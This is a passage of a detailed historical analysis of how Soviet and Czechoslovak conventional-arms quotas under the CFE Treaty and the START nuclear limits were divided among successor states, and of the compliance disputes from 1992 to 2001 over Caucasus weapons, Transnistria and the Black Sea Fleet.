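On 10 July all 29 states agreed to apply the whole treaty from 17 July, for 120 days or until it entered into force. The Federation of American Scientists copy of the text describes this as "an improvement to the Treaty". The phrase probably refers to Article XVI, which lets the Joint Consultative Group agree on improvements.

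The Helsinki document also made 17 July the starting date for every deadline that the treaty ties to entry into force, so a state could not gain time by delaying its ratification. The 40 months for reductions would end in mid-November 1995. Each state had to complete a quarter of its liability in each category by mid-November 1993 and 60 per cent a year later. If the eight successors' tank liabilities totalled 7,575, they would have to dispose of about 1,894 tanks by the first date and 4,545 by the second.

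The press did not always distinguish provisional application from entry into force. In *Europe arms treaty comes into force*, Bellamy (1992) reported in *The Independent* that the treaty would come into force just after midnight on 17 July, although he noted that Belarus and Armenia expected problems in ratifying it. The difference mattered because provisional application was due to lapse in mid-November, and without the missing ratifications the parties would have had to negotiate an extension.

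Armenia deposited its ratification on 12 October, and Belarus and Kazakhstan followed on 30 October. The treaty entered into force ten days later, on 9 November 1992, less than a week before the 120 days ran out. Kazakhstan's quota was zero in every category, but the treaty could not enter into force for the other 28 states until Kazakhstan ratified it.

### Did Azerbaijan and Georgia ratify the Tashkent Agreement?

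Weitz (2015), in *Moscow CFE Kill Threatens Caucasus Stability*, reports that Azerbaijan and Georgia never ratified the Tashkent Agreement. If so, the agreement would never have entered into force for any of the eight states, because Article 12 requires all of them to deposit their ratifications with Belarus first.

Weitz gives no source, and his account has errors elsewhere. He puts the Soviet tank quota at 13,500 instead of 13,150 and leaves Kazakhstan out of the list of states that reached the agreement. These mistakes are a reason to look for other evidence about ratification, though they do not show that he is wrong about it.

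Georgia ratified the CFE Treaty on 6 July 1992 and Azerbaijan on 9 July. The Tashkent Agreement required each state to ratify it at the same time as the treaty. But states sent their ratifications of the agreement to the Belarusian archives and those of the treaty to the Dutch government, so Dutch records cannot show whether Georgia and Azerbaijan ratified the agreement.

Moldova's official text lists the Tashkent Agreement as in force for Moldova from 16 July 1992, but this date is almost certainly wrong. The agreement needed ratification by all eight states to enter into force, and Belarus and Kazakhstan did not deposit their ratifications of the CFE Treaty until 30 October. If they ratified the treaty and the agreement together, as the agreement required, the agreement could not have been in force in July. The listed date is ten days after Moldova deposited its own ratification of the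 treaty, so an official probably counted ten days from then without checking whether the other seven states had ratified.

Declarations from 1997, when the parties revised the flank limits, are more helpful. They appear in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Final document of the first conference to review the operation*. Georgia's parliament declared that the Tashkent Agreement's procedures "are still in force". It probably would not have said this if it had never approved the agreement, although it could have meant that the procedures applied through the Oslo document. It also refused to negotiate a reallocation of the quotas until the parties had dealt with weapons outside anyone's control. Ukraine reserved its rights and obligations under the Tashkent Agreement.

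Azerbaijan's declaration, made jointly with the United States, relies on the quotas notified under Article VII of the treaty and does not mention the Tashkent Agreement. The omission fits Weitz's report but is weak evidence for it, because the United States had no reason to cite an agreement it had not joined. On balance, his claim is doubtful for Georgia and unproven for Azerbaijan.

Even if he is right about both, their quotas would still bind them. Each had notified its limit of 220 tanks under Article VII and ratified the treaty that made this limit binding. Both had also signed the Oslo document, which applied the liability formula to them whether or not the Tashkent Agreement had taken effect. The Dutch Treaty Database lists both as having signed the CFE Treaty on 19 November 1990, before either was independent. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office gives the more literal date of 5 June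 1992.

The consent rule would be in more doubt. Under the CFE Treaty alone, if Ukraine gave up 50 tanks, Azerbaijan could take them without Armenia's permission, unless the older Budapest rule still applied to the Soviet Union's successors. The Tashkent Agreement would have given Armenia a veto.

Some smaller arrangements would also lose their clearest legal basis. The treaty limits bridge-laying vehicles only for each group as a whole, so Georgia's limit of eight comes from the Tashkent Agreement. So does the automatic transfer of the rocket forces' carriers to Russia.

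## Two other divisions: Czechoslovakia's quota and the Soviet nuclear limits

Eight days after the Tashkent meeting, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed a protocol with the United States in Lisbon. It made the four states joint successors to the Soviet Union under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but gave none of them a quota of its own. The following January, the Czech Republic and Slovakia divided Czechoslovakia's CFE quota by a fixed ratio. The eight states at Tashkent apparently never agreed on a fixed ratio for dividing the Soviet quota.

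### Czechoslovakia: two-thirds and one-third

Czechoslovakia dissolved on 1 January 1993. Eleven days later, in Prague, the two new governments signed an agreement on carrying out the CFE Treaty (1993), which sets these quotas:

| | Czechoslovakia | Exact two-thirds | Czech Republic | Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,435 | 956.7 | 957 | 478 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 2,050 | 1,366.7 | 1,367 | 683 |
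| Artillery pieces | 1,150 | 766.7 | 767 | 383 |
| Combat aircraft | 345 | 230 | 230 | 115 |
| Attack helicopters | 75 | 50 | 50 | 25 |

Every quota is two-thirds or one-third of the old one, rounded to the nearest whole weapon.

The agreement does not explain the ratio, but it matches the one in the constitutional act of 13 November 1992 on dividing federal property, *Ústavný zákon o delení majetku Českej a Slovenskej Federatívnej Republiky* (Zbierka zákonov, 1992). Under the act, land and buildings went to the republic where they stood. Most other property went to the Czech Republic and Slovakia in a two-to-one ratio, which the act describes as a division by population. The act did not itself divide the quota, because a treaty limit is not property.

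In *Relics of Cold War*, Tůma (2006) attributes the ratio to population and geographical size. Population fits better, since the Czech Republic had about 10.3 million people and Slovakia 5.3 million, a ratio of 1.95 to one. The ratio of their land areas was only 1.6 to one, which would have given the Czech Republic about 885 tanks instead of 957.

The two states also divided the army two to one. The federal general staff began moving equipment on 1 November 1992, completed most transfers within two months and finished by 31 October 1993. Of the 3,208 tanks that Czechoslovakia had held in July 1992, the two governments counted 2,135 as Czech. They divided the reduction liability in the same way, so the Czech Republic had to destroy at least 846 tanks and Slovakia 423. Because the quotas, weapons and liabilities all followed the same ratio, neither state received a large surplus with a small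 quota. The Czechoslovak army moved equipment to fit the agreed shares, whereas at Tashkent the shares of the largest states seem to have followed the equipment they already had.

Czechoslovakia had set aside 500 tanks, 710 armoured combat vehicles, 778 artillery pieces and 88 aircraft for export. The two governments also agreed that each would add to its reduction liability any of its share of these weapons that it had not exported by the end of 1993. Tůma reports that the Czech army had destroyed 4,207 weapons by November 1995, well above the 2,969 in the Prague agreement. Unsold export weapons probably account for much of the difference.

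Much of the Czech-Slovak agreement follows the Tashkent text, including the joint ceiling, the 14-day period for answering a request for a larger quota, and the guarantee that foreign inspectors would not lose access. But it took effect on signature, whereas the Tashkent Agreement needed eight ratifications. The Tashkent Agreement also lets a state leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, while the Czech-Slovak agreement allows withdrawal only under the CFE Treaty's rules.

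Its rule on larger quotas is less clear. One sentence allows an increase only if the other state agrees. Under the next paragraph, a state that fails to get this agreement is to "follow relevant procedures and provisions of the Treaty". That could mean that Slovakia, for example, may raise its quota over Czech objections if another eastern state makes a matching cut.

The other parties to the CFE Treaty also had to accept the division. They met in Vienna on 5 February 1993 at the request of the two new states, according to the conference record, *Joint Extraordinary Conference Relating to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1993). As at Oslo, they agreed on how to interpret the treaty without changing its wording, this time with 30 parties instead of 29. Both new states were entirely in the central part of the treaty area, so there were no flank limits to divide.

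Twenty-seven states signed that day, but the document could enter into force only when all 30 had signed. Georgia signed last, on 6 July, according to the signature list in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Document of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1994). The delay probably had little practical effect, since the Czech Republic and Slovakia had already agreed to carry out the treaty from 1 January.

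### START: one limit for four states

According to the Arms Control Association, START limited the United States and the Soviet Union each to 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine had 176 Soviet intercontinental missiles, Kazakhstan 104 and Belarus 81, as Budjeryn (2022) reports in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. Russia had most of the rest of the nuclear arsenal.

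Western governments had accepted that several new states would keep tanks, but the United States insisted that only one should keep nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, one of which was the Soviet Union. Dividing the START limits among four successors could have replaced the Soviet Union with four nuclear-weapon states.

The negotiators considered making Russia the only successor under START and treating the other three as "basing countries", according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*. This would have avoided any suggestion that the three owned the weapons on their territory, but they objected that it did not properly recognise their independence. In January, the republics had rejected Russia's claim to be the sole heir to the CFE Treaty for a similar reason.

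In the text signed on 23 May, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Lisbon Protocol* (1992), all four states took on the Soviet Union's obligations and agreed to arrange "among themselves" how to meet the limits. The limits applied to their combined holdings, and according to the US analysis, "no separate quotas are established for individual states". The United States could make ten inspections a year of the warheads on missiles, in whichever of the four states it chose, and the four together could make ten in the United States.

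A permanent joint limit would have left open which state had to cut its weapons if the total was too high. But Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised in the protocol to join the NPT without nuclear weapons. In separate, legally binding letters to the US president, each also committed to eliminate all nuclear weapons and strategic arms on its territory within seven years of START's entry into force. The three states insisted on letters because a protocol that disarmed only them would have made them look unequal to Russia. All four successors had equal legal standing, but only Russia would keep nuclear weapons.

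The joint limit also reduced the cuts Russia had to make. START required the Soviet Union to halve its launchers for the SS-18, its largest missile, from 308 to 154. Kazakhstan had 104 of them and agreed to eliminate them all (Pifer 2011, *The Trilateral Process*). Russia had the other 204, so it had to give up only 50. If each state had halved its own launchers, Russia would have lost 102 and Kazakhstan could have kept 52.

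### Ukraine applies the cuts to its own share

Ukraine's parliament voted on 18 November 1993 to ratify START, but with reservations that undid much of the Lisbon agreement. The Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) declared the nuclear weapons in the country Ukrainian state property and refused to be bound by the promise to join the NPT. It also committed Ukraine to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads.

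START required cuts of these percentages across the whole Soviet arsenal, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ukraine OKs Nuclear Arms Treaty but Limits Its Scope* (1993). Applied to Ukraine, they meant removing 63 of the 176 missiles and 520 of the 1,240 warheads there. In 1992, two Ukrainian officers had likewise argued that every republic should cut its tank holdings by the same proportion.

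This was numerically consistent with START, because the four states' combined arsenal would have met the overall limits if each had made the same proportional cuts. The Lisbon Protocol did not set national shares, so the parliament could set its own. But the resolution contradicted Ukraine's promise to join the NPT and President Leonid Kravchuk's letter to the US president. The letter was binding only if Ukraine ratified START, and the resolution did not mention the letter.

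The Russian government called the reservations incompatible with the treaty, in a statement circulated by its UN ambassador (Vorontsov, 1993, *Letter dated 26 November 1993 from the Permanent Representative*). It complained that the remaining weapons "would belong to Ukraine" and said Russia could no longer service them without violating the NPT. Budjeryn argues that Ukraine's ownership claim was not an attempt to keep a nuclear deterrent. The resolution partly supports her argument, because it promises gradual nuclear disarmament in return for security guarantees and makes further cuts depend on foreign aid and payment for the material in the warheads.

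Ukraine could bargain because START could not enter into force until all four successors had exchanged ratifications with the United States, and the other three had already ratified it. Russia had also made it a condition that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan first join the NPT. PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024) adds that Russia required each of them to conclude an agreement with it on carrying out START.

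An attempt by Russia and Ukraine to settle the matter alone had failed in September. The United States then took a larger part in the talks, and the three presidents signed a settlement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its strategic warheads to Russia. In return it would receive compensation for the uranium in them, US help with dismantling missiles and silos, and security assurances.

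START entered into force on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT. The last warheads left Ukraine by 1 June 1996, and Ukraine eliminated its last missile silo in 2001. The settlement included no way to enforce the security assurances, which Russia violated when it seized Crimea in 2014.

### The three settlements compared

| | Soviet CFE quota | Czechoslovak CFE quota | Soviet START limits |
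|---|---|---|---|
| Successors | Eight states | Two states | Four states |
| Form of the limits | National quotas | National quotas | Joint limit, with three states going to zero |
| Basis for the shares | Bargaining, with no known formula | Two to one, by population | All remaining weapons in Russia |
| Others whose consent they needed | 21 CFE parties | 28 CFE parties | The United States |
| From dissolution to agreement | Under five months | Eleven days | Five months |
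| From dissolution to entry into force | Over ten months | Six months | Almost three years |
| Left unsettled | Who must destroy weapons that no state accepts | Whether one state can veto the other's increase | How to enforce Ukraine's security assurances |

In all three cases, every state that took part in the division became a successor. The law did not require this, since negotiators seriously considered making Russia the sole successor under both Soviet treaties. The other republics rejected the idea each time, and neither treaty could work on their territory without their cooperation.

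The national quotas at Tashkent were also a choice, although a joint limit would have worked poorly there. A joint limit suited START because three of the four states had promised to give up all their nuclear weapons. Under CFE, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus all meant to keep thousands of tanks and other ground weapons. After plans for a joint army collapsed, no common authority could have decided which of them had to cut if the total was too high. The joint duty to destroy weapons that the eight states accepted at Oslo had the same weakness.

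Outsiders influenced the shares most in the nuclear case. The CFE parties had to approve both conventional divisions but apparently did not propose any state's share. The United States insisted that three of the four START successors end up with no nuclear weapons, and it helped pay for their disarmament.

The Soviet successor states used no formula at Tashkent, and adopting one would probably have been harder for them than for the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which applied theirs quickly. Those two states were on friendly terms, and a general staff could still move equipment between them. A population formula for the Soviet quota might have required Ukraine to hand tanks to Russia, and Armenia to accept a smaller quota than Azerbaijan in the middle of their war.

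The Czechs and Slovaks were quick partly because they could copy much of the Tashkent text and the Oslo procedure. The nuclear talks took longest, but the three cases also differed in the weapons, the number of states and the relations among those states. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from that of choosing a joint limit or national quotas.

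## 1992 to 2001: unclaimed weapons in the Caucasus and the undivided Black Sea Fleet

The eight successor states had until 16 November 1995 to reduce their holdings to the quotas they had agreed at Tashkent. By that date, Russia and Ukraine had declared holdings within their quotas, but Belarus was late. In the Caucasus, no government would take responsibility for hundreds of tanks and armoured vehicles that the Soviet army had left there. Russia and Ukraine also left a separate joint reduction unfinished while they argued over the Black Sea Fleet.

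### What the three largest states cut

The table below combines all five kinds of weapon. The figures for holdings come from declarations collected in the US On-Site Inspection Agency's history, in a chapter the Federation of American Scientists put online as *Residual Levels*.

| | Holdings, July 1992 | Holdings, November 1995 | Net fall | Tashkent quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | 17,336 (41%) | 28,635 |
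| Ukraine | 18,341 | 13,950 | 4,391 (24%) | 14,590 |
| Belarus | 9,309 | 7,251 | 2,058 (22%) | 6,355 |

Together the three states' holdings fell by 23,785 weapons, more than the 19,689 by which the Soviet Union had exceeded its quota. This net fall may include exports and transfers as well as destroyed weapons. In November 1995 the Russian general staff said that Russia had met its liabilities by reducing "far more than 10,000" weapons (Wallner 1997, *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*). The treaty was not the only cause of the fall. Russia ended up 3,279 weapons below its combined quota, which the treaty did not require, and the inspection agency's history on the Federation of American Scientists site attributes the size of the Russian cuts largely to economic and political pressures.

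In July 1992 Russia declared 49 per cent of the tanks reported by the successor states and Ukraine 32 per cent, close to their Tashkent shares of 48.7 and 31.0 per cent of the tank quota. This supports the view that the largest quotas followed the equipment already in place, although Armenia and Georgia declared nothing that month. Belarus fits this pattern less well, with 18 per cent of the declared tanks but only 13.7 per cent of the quota. It therefore had to give up almost half of its tanks, compared with about a third for Russia and Ukraine.

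Belarus stopped destroying weapons in February 1995, saying it could not afford to continue. It wanted to sell its surplus tanks instead and hoped for Western money. The NATO countries protested, without effect. Belarus resumed in October, after Germany's foreign minister promised support and the first technical help arrived, but by then it could not meet the deadline. In November it was still 520 tanks and 384 armoured combat vehicles over its quotas. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Belarus promised to comply by April or May 1996.

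Weapons awaiting export did not count against a quota, which made such promises harder to check. In 1996 Belarus listed almost 300 tanks as awaiting export, then exchanged almost 150 of them for tanks in active units. Ukraine's list grew from nothing in 1992 to more than 700 weapons in 1997. In a June 1998 report to Congress, the US government called the Ukrainian increase a "trend that bears watching" but found no sign that Ukraine was using the exempt weapons as a reserve, according to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*.

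Wallner calculates that the 30 parties to the treaty had together carried out 95 per cent of the required reductions by the deadline. That percentage depends on the liabilities the parties had declared, and some parties in the Caucasus had declared none.

### Weapons that no government would accept

The Tashkent Agreement divided quotas, not specific pieces of equipment. According to the Federation of American Scientists chapter on the successor states, the Russian army was supposed to hand over each state's share of the equipment as it withdrew. Much of what it handed over in the Caucasus was old, broken or stripped of parts, and the new governments rejected several hundred tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces.

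Russia listed these weapons as transferred, but Armenia's figures did not match. In January 1993 Armenia told the other parties that some of the equipment lacked essential parts, and implied that it would neither count nor destroy it. Azerbaijan took the same position. As a result, some weapons that the Soviet Union had declared in 1990 no longer appeared in any state's holdings.

A government had little reason to accept a wrecked tank. The tank was useless in battle but would count towards the state's holdings, and a state already at its quota would have to pay to destroy it under foreign inspection. Destroying weapons under the treaty was expensive even for rich countries. Wallner puts the cost of Germany's reductions at more than 100 million marks. But Russia could remove a wreck from the list at no cost by recording it as transferred.

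Other weapons never reached a government because armed groups had seized them or the fighting had destroyed them. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted the parties to recognise their combat losses, but the treaty made no allowance for them, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* explains. There was good reason for this strictness, because inspectors could not visit the battlefields around Nagorno-Karabakh and the other parties would have had to take each side's word for how many tanks it had lost.

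Azerbaijan declared 397 weapons in July 1992 and 1,539 in November 1995, but it never declared a reduction liability. In 1995 it exceeded its quotas by 65 tanks, 615 armoured combat vehicles and 58 artillery pieces. It had acknowledged receiving weapons from Russia and Ukraine, and the US report of 1998 concluded that these implied a liability of at least 1,000. Azerbaijan replied that it would not begin "disarmament" until the conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh ended.

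Azerbaijan's concern was understandable, since it had lost control of part of its territory and expected to need the weapons. But it had accepted its quotas in May 1992, when the war was already under way. Armenia had accepted the same limits, so Azerbaijan was in effect suspending an agreement that also restrained its enemy.

Armenia declared no liability in the first two years of the reduction period. It later said it had disposed of its entire surplus, but it had not followed the treaty's procedures, so nobody could verify the claim.

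Georgia made no declaration in either July 1992 or November 1995. It was in a civil war and disputed the number of weapons that others attributed to it from the Tashkent division. It also could not count or destroy equipment in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it did not control. At the end of the reduction period, the Joint Consultative Group stated that Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia were not complying with the treaty. By 1998 the US no longer listed Georgia as a violator, but it still listed Armenia and Azerbaijan.

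### The gap in the joint liability

Under the formula agreed at Oslo, the eight states' liabilities had to add up to at least the Soviet Union's own. When they exchanged data on 15 December 1992, the sum was too small for tanks and armoured combat vehicles. The gap then changed as follows:

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | 1,789 | 819 | 2,608 |
| November 1994 | 539 | 1,394 | 1,933 |
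| June 1998 | not published | not published | about 2,100 |
| 2001 | not published | not published | 1,970 |

The figures for 1992 and 1994 come from *Reduction Years*, and the figure for 1998 comes from Boese's article. The last figure comes from Lachowski's chapter *Conventional arms control* (2002) in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

In December 1992 the eight states had declared more reductions than required in the other categories: 68 artillery pieces, 401 aircraft and 115 helicopters more. These surpluses did not close the gap, because the formula applies to each kind of weapon separately. A helicopter surplus was possible even though the Soviet Union had been slightly below its helicopter quota and had none to destroy. One successor could hold more helicopters than its share while another held fewer, and the state with too many still had to cut.

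Two years of discussion reduced the tank gap by 70 per cent, but the gap in armoured combat vehicles grew by 575. The inspection agency's history gives no reason for the increase. The total gap hardly changed after 1994, and the 1,970 weapons still missing in 2001 were a tenth of the original Soviet liability.

Azerbaijan's undeclared liability of at least 1,000 would account for about half of the 1998 gap. Armenia's share can be roughly estimated from the 1,256 ground weapons that the agency's history mistakenly lists as Armenia's quotas. If these are the weapons Russia recorded as handed over, Armenia received 531 more than it was allowed, and the two states together would account for about three-quarters of the gap. The rest could have been in Georgia or Moldova, or been wrecks that no longer existed.

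The parties neither assigned the missing weapons to particular states nor accepted that the weapons were gone and lowered the joint liability, although in principle they could have done either. The Joint Consultative Group discussed the conflicting Russian and Armenian figures without resolving them.

The parties reviewed the treaty in May 1996. The Federation of American Scientists' *Final Document of the First Conference* (1996) expresses concern about equipment "unaccounted for and uncontrolled within the Treaty", calls for "relevant political solutions" and refers the matter back to the Joint Consultative Group. This treated the missing weapons mainly as a consequence of the unresolved wars, which was reasonable for equipment held by separatists but less convincing for weapons that Azerbaijan admitted receiving.

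The following year the states disagreed about whether to link the problem to a revision of the flank limits, as Georgia's parliament had done. Armenia declared that the two issues had no legal or procedural link, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. The second review conference, in 2001, again referred the matter to the Joint Consultative Group. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) still listed the joint obligation as unfulfilled.

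Most parties could accept the missing equipment because it did not upset the balance between East and West that the treaty was meant to secure. In November 1995 the eastern group's declared holdings were below its limits for all five kinds of weapon. The governments in the Caucasus had the most reason to worry, but they were also the ones withholding the information.

### Russia's undeclared deliveries to Armenia

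In early 1997 it emerged that Russia had also been sending Armenia weapons that neither state had declared. General Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the defence committee in the lower house of Russia's parliament, first made the charge, and Aman Tuleyev, the minister for relations with the Commonwealth of Independent States, then took it up. On 28 February Armenia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1997) dismissed the story as unofficial information that no interested party had confirmed.

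Within weeks, Russia's defence minister, Igor Rodionov, confirmed the deliveries to Armenia. An investigative commission had told him that his ministry delivered 84 T-72 tanks and 50 infantry fighting vehicles between 1994 and 1996 without government clearance, at a cost to the state of 270 billion roubles. The Jamestown Foundation's *Unlawful Russian Armor Deliveries to Armenia Confirmed* reports that the chief military prosecutor opened proceedings. The US compliance report of 1998 also lists 116 artillery pieces.

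On 14 March Azerbaijan's parliament appealed to President Boris Yeltsin over the deliveries (Milli Majlis of Azerbaijan 1997). President Heydar Aliyev then urged Yeltsin to recover the arms, which Azerbaijan valued at a billion dollars or more, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1997). RFE/RL (1997) also reported that in May the US Senate made its approval of the revised flank limits conditional on a presidential report, due by 1 August, on whether Armenia had been passing weapons to the separatists in Nagorno-Karabakh.

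Armenia declared 102 tanks in November 1995 against a quota of 220, so Russia could have supplied another 84 openly and within the treaty. The violation was the failure to report them. Armenia had no room for more armoured vehicles, however, because it had declared 285 against a quota of 220.

### Significant to whom?

The US report of 1998 concluded that none of the successor states' violations was "militarily significant". This was plainly true for NATO, since the 84 tanks equalled 0.6 per cent of the 14,156 that its members declared in November 1995.

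The numbers were large for Armenia and Azerbaijan. The next table adds the Russian deliveries to Armenia's declared holdings of November 1995 and compares the total with Azerbaijan's.

| | Armenia, declared | Armenia with the deliveries | Azerbaijan, declared | Quota of each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 102 | 186 | 285 | 220 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 285 | 335 | 835 | 220 |
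| Artillery pieces | 225 | 341 | 343 | 285 |

On the declared figures, Azerbaijan had almost three times as many tanks as Armenia and 50 percent more artillery. If the deliveries are counted, it had about three tanks for every two of Armenia's and no lead in artillery. The second column is an upper estimate, because some of the weapons arrived in 1996. It also leaves out any weapons held by the Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan said included undeclared treaty-limited equipment.

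Azerbaijan also violated its quota. Its 738 excess ground weapons outnumbered the 625 weapons of all kinds that Armenia declared. The equal quotas set at Tashkent therefore did not match either state's real strength in the years after the May 1994 ceasefire.

US officials eventually acknowledged the local danger that the Senate intelligence committee had pointed out in 1991. The State Department's 2011 report repeats that the violations are not significant to the United States or to NATO as a whole, but adds that Azerbaijan's excess weapons and the unreported weapons in Armenia "may be militarily significant to those two states". The 1998 judgement, which was about American interests, did little to reassure a government in Baku or Yerevan that had accepted a limit of 220 tanks on the understanding that its enemy would do the same.

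Azerbaijan's declared excess fell to 316 weapons by the end of 1997, and in January 2002 it declared 220 tanks, 210 armoured combat vehicles and 282 artillery pieces, all within its quotas. Armenia declared 110, 146 and 229 in the same categories. The two states continued to dispute each other's data. In October 2001 Armenia reported eight additional T-54 and T-55 tanks that it had assembled from parts left after border clashes in 1992–94. Azerbaijan objected that the tanks Armenia had reported losing were all T-72s, a newer type. Armenia answered that it had rebuilt the eight from tanks that Azerbaijan had lost.

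### Moldova and Transnistria

Moldova's quota allowed it 210 tanks, but in November 1995 it declared none. The tanks in the country belonged to Russia and stood in Transnistria, a strip of eastern Moldova that separatists controlled. The former Soviet 14th Army had its bases and depots there.

Russia declared this equipment as its own, so it counted against Russia's quota rather than Moldova's. Moldova's legal protection was the treaty's rule that a state may station forces in another only with the host's consent, which Moldova had not given. Moldova's 1994 constitution makes the country permanently neutral, and when Moldova approved the revised flank limits in 1997, it declared that it did not accept the presence of foreign forces.

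The rule did little to get Russian troops out. Moldova and Russia signed a withdrawal agreement in 1994, but it never entered into force. The 1996 review conference stressed the importance of consent but also supported the bilateral talks under way, which left Moldova to negotiate the withdrawal with Russia.

At a 1999 summit in Istanbul, Russia promised to remove or destroy its treaty-limited equipment in Moldova by the end of 2001 and to withdraw its troops by the end of 2002. Progress was slow at first, with only one trainload of equipment leaving the country in the seven months before June 2001, according to Boese's *CFE Review Conference Held; Russian Compliance Urged*. Part of the difficulty was a Russian depot with about 42,000 tons of ammunition. Moldova did not want Russia to leave the ammunition behind, because the separatists would probably have taken it.

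The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) agreed to pay for disposing of the weapons, and destruction began under its supervision in June 2001. In July and August the Russian forces made significant progress in dismantling and removing 108 tanks, 131 armoured combat vehicles and 125 heavy artillery pieces. The separatist authorities then resisted until Russia agreed to reduce the region's debt. In mid-November, six weeks ahead of the deadline, Russia announced that the last of its treaty-limited equipment had gone, though some troops and much of the ammunition stayed.

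Russia had also transferred some treaty-limited equipment to the Transnistrian authorities, and its withdrawal did not affect those weapons. Moldova's ambassador was still asking for their removal in October 2009. The weapons were on Moldovan territory, but the Moldovan government could neither inspect nor destroy them. Outside money and pressure had been effective for the equipment that Russia acknowledged as its own, but the other parties could hold no state responsible for the equipment in separatist hands.

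### The pledge of 14 June 1991

The joint reduction that Russia and Ukraine left unfinished originated in a dispute between the Soviet Union and the other 21 signatories. When the Soviet Union declared its holdings in November 1990, it left out more than 6,000 weapons held by organisations such as the naval infantry, the coastal defence forces and the rocket forces. It later corrected its data but still excluded almost 5,500. The other signatories insisted that the treaty covered tanks regardless of which service held them.

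The two sides settled the dispute without either giving up its reading of the treaty, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains. On 14 June 1991 the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement outside the treaty. It capped the equipment of the naval infantry and coastal defence forces at the levels of November 1990, and promised to keep those weapons and the army's together within the Soviet quota. It also promised an additional reduction. The text, available online in the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Statements*, gives these figures:

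| | Coastal defence cap | Naval infantry cap | Additional reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 813 | 120 | 933 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 972 | 753 | 1,725 |
| Artillery pieces | 846 | 234 | 1,080 |

The additional reduction equals the sum of the two caps because the Soviet liability of 7,575 tanks left out the 933 naval tanks. Once these also had to fit within the quota, the excess rose by 933 to 8,508. The same calculation gives additional reductions of 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces.

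The Soviet Union could destroy any 933 tanks, such as old ones from army depots, and let the naval troops keep theirs. It had to destroy half of the tanks and artillery inside the treaty area. It could move the other half east if it destroyed an equal number there in view of satellites. When US lawyers pointed out that half of 933 is 466.5, the Soviet negotiators called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467 inside the area.

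The terms for armoured combat vehicles were easier. The Soviet Union would destroy or convert 972 of them, again half in the treaty area and half in the east. The other 753 were light armoured carriers, which it needed only to modify by replacing the seats along one side with ammunition racks. They then no longer counted under the treaty. *Reduction Years* gives the total reduction as 972 vehicles, apparently because it leaves out these 753.

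On the same day, the Soviet Union also made a politically but not legally binding pledge to destroy 14,500 of the weapons it had moved beyond the Urals before signing the treaty. Russia had met only about a third of this pledge by the deadline at the end of 1995. The other parties then gave it until 2000 and accepted cheaper methods, including leaving vehicles in the open with their hoods raised until they decayed. By the 2001 review conference, Russia had destroyed or converted the full 14,500, although it still had 2,300 more tanks to scrap under the revised terms. This pledge came closer to completion than the legally binding one, probably because Russia was responsible for nearly all of it and the other parties had allowed cheaper methods.

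### Dividing the Black Sea Fleet

After Tashkent, Russia and Ukraine still had to settle their shares of the additional reduction. These could naturally have been based on the naval troops each state ended up with, but the two governments still disputed the Black Sea Fleet's troops. The negotiators at Tashkent had found the fleet too difficult to divide and left it to the governments to settle.

In 1995 the fleet had about 48,000 personnel. Its land troops were a coastal defence division and a naval infantry brigade, with 225 tanks, 668 armoured vehicles and 117 artillery pieces. The tanks were about a quarter of those in the joint reduction, and the artillery about a ninth. Russia and Ukraine could therefore have carried out most of the reduction regardless of who owned the fleet, if they had agreed on their shares of the cuts.

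The Tashkent Agreement had divided the army's tanks largely according to which state controlled them, but control of the Black Sea Fleet was disputed. The fleet's main bases were in Crimea, which was Ukrainian territory, while most of its sailors and officers were Russian. Its commander and senior officers resisted handing any of it to Ukraine. Ukraine could not easily take over ships with Russian crews, and Russia needed Ukraine's agreement to keep the bases.

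Yeltsin and President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine agreed in June 1993 to split the Black Sea Fleet roughly in half between September 1993 and 1996. The agreement failed almost at once, because Russian naval officers objected to transferring anything and Ukrainian commanders objected to giving up territory at the bases. The two governments renegotiated it that September, again in April 1994 and once more in February 1996. Two months later, Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, stopped the division of the fleet because the two sides still disagreed about where Russia's share would be based.

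In the meantime, neither state destroyed any of the fleet's land troops' equipment, and the inspection agency's history describes both as violating the treaty for that reason. This is slightly misleading, since the 1991 pledge let them destroy other weapons instead. It is more accurate to fault both for not completing the additional reduction by November 1995.

Wallner adds that counting the Black Sea Fleet would have put both states over their ceilings. For ground weapons, this appears to be true only of Ukraine. Adding the fleet's 225 tanks and 668 armoured vehicles to its declared holdings would have put Ukraine 171 tanks and 537 vehicles over its quota. Russia, with the same weapons added, would still have been 683 tanks and 440 vehicles under its quota. This gave Ukraine a reason to be careful about what it claimed, because taking all the fleet's tanks would have forced it to give up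 others.

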